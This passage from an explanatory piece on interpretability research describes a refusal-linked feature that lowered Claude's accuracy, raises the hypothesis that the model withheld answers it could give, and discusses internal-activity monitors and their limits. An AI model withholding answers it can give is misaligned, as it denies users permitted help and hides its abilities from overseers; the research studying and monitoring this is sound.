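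The researchers traced much of this drop in accuracy to a single feature associated with refusal. Together with features that detect harm, it reduced Claude's attention to the correct option. Suppressing that feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. The researchers didn't have to work out how Claude knew the answers.

This helps a forecaster because the low score alone could mean either that the added text confused the model or that the model was withholding answers it could still give. If the second explanation is right, it would be useful to check harmless questions that might activate the same feature, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons, and unrelated text of the same length should lower the score less. However, the experiment repaired failures that the researchers had already measured, and Anthropic presents it as an early result. Finding out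 whether the feature predicts new failures would take a separate test.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards partial accounts. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity, investigating the causes of misbehaviour and anticipating how training will affect a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving particular problems.

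The Anthropic team found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but has made more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can flag a failure nobody predicted because it examines each case as it arises. But its developers also built it from a sample of inputs, so they have to keep checking it against known failures as the inputs change.
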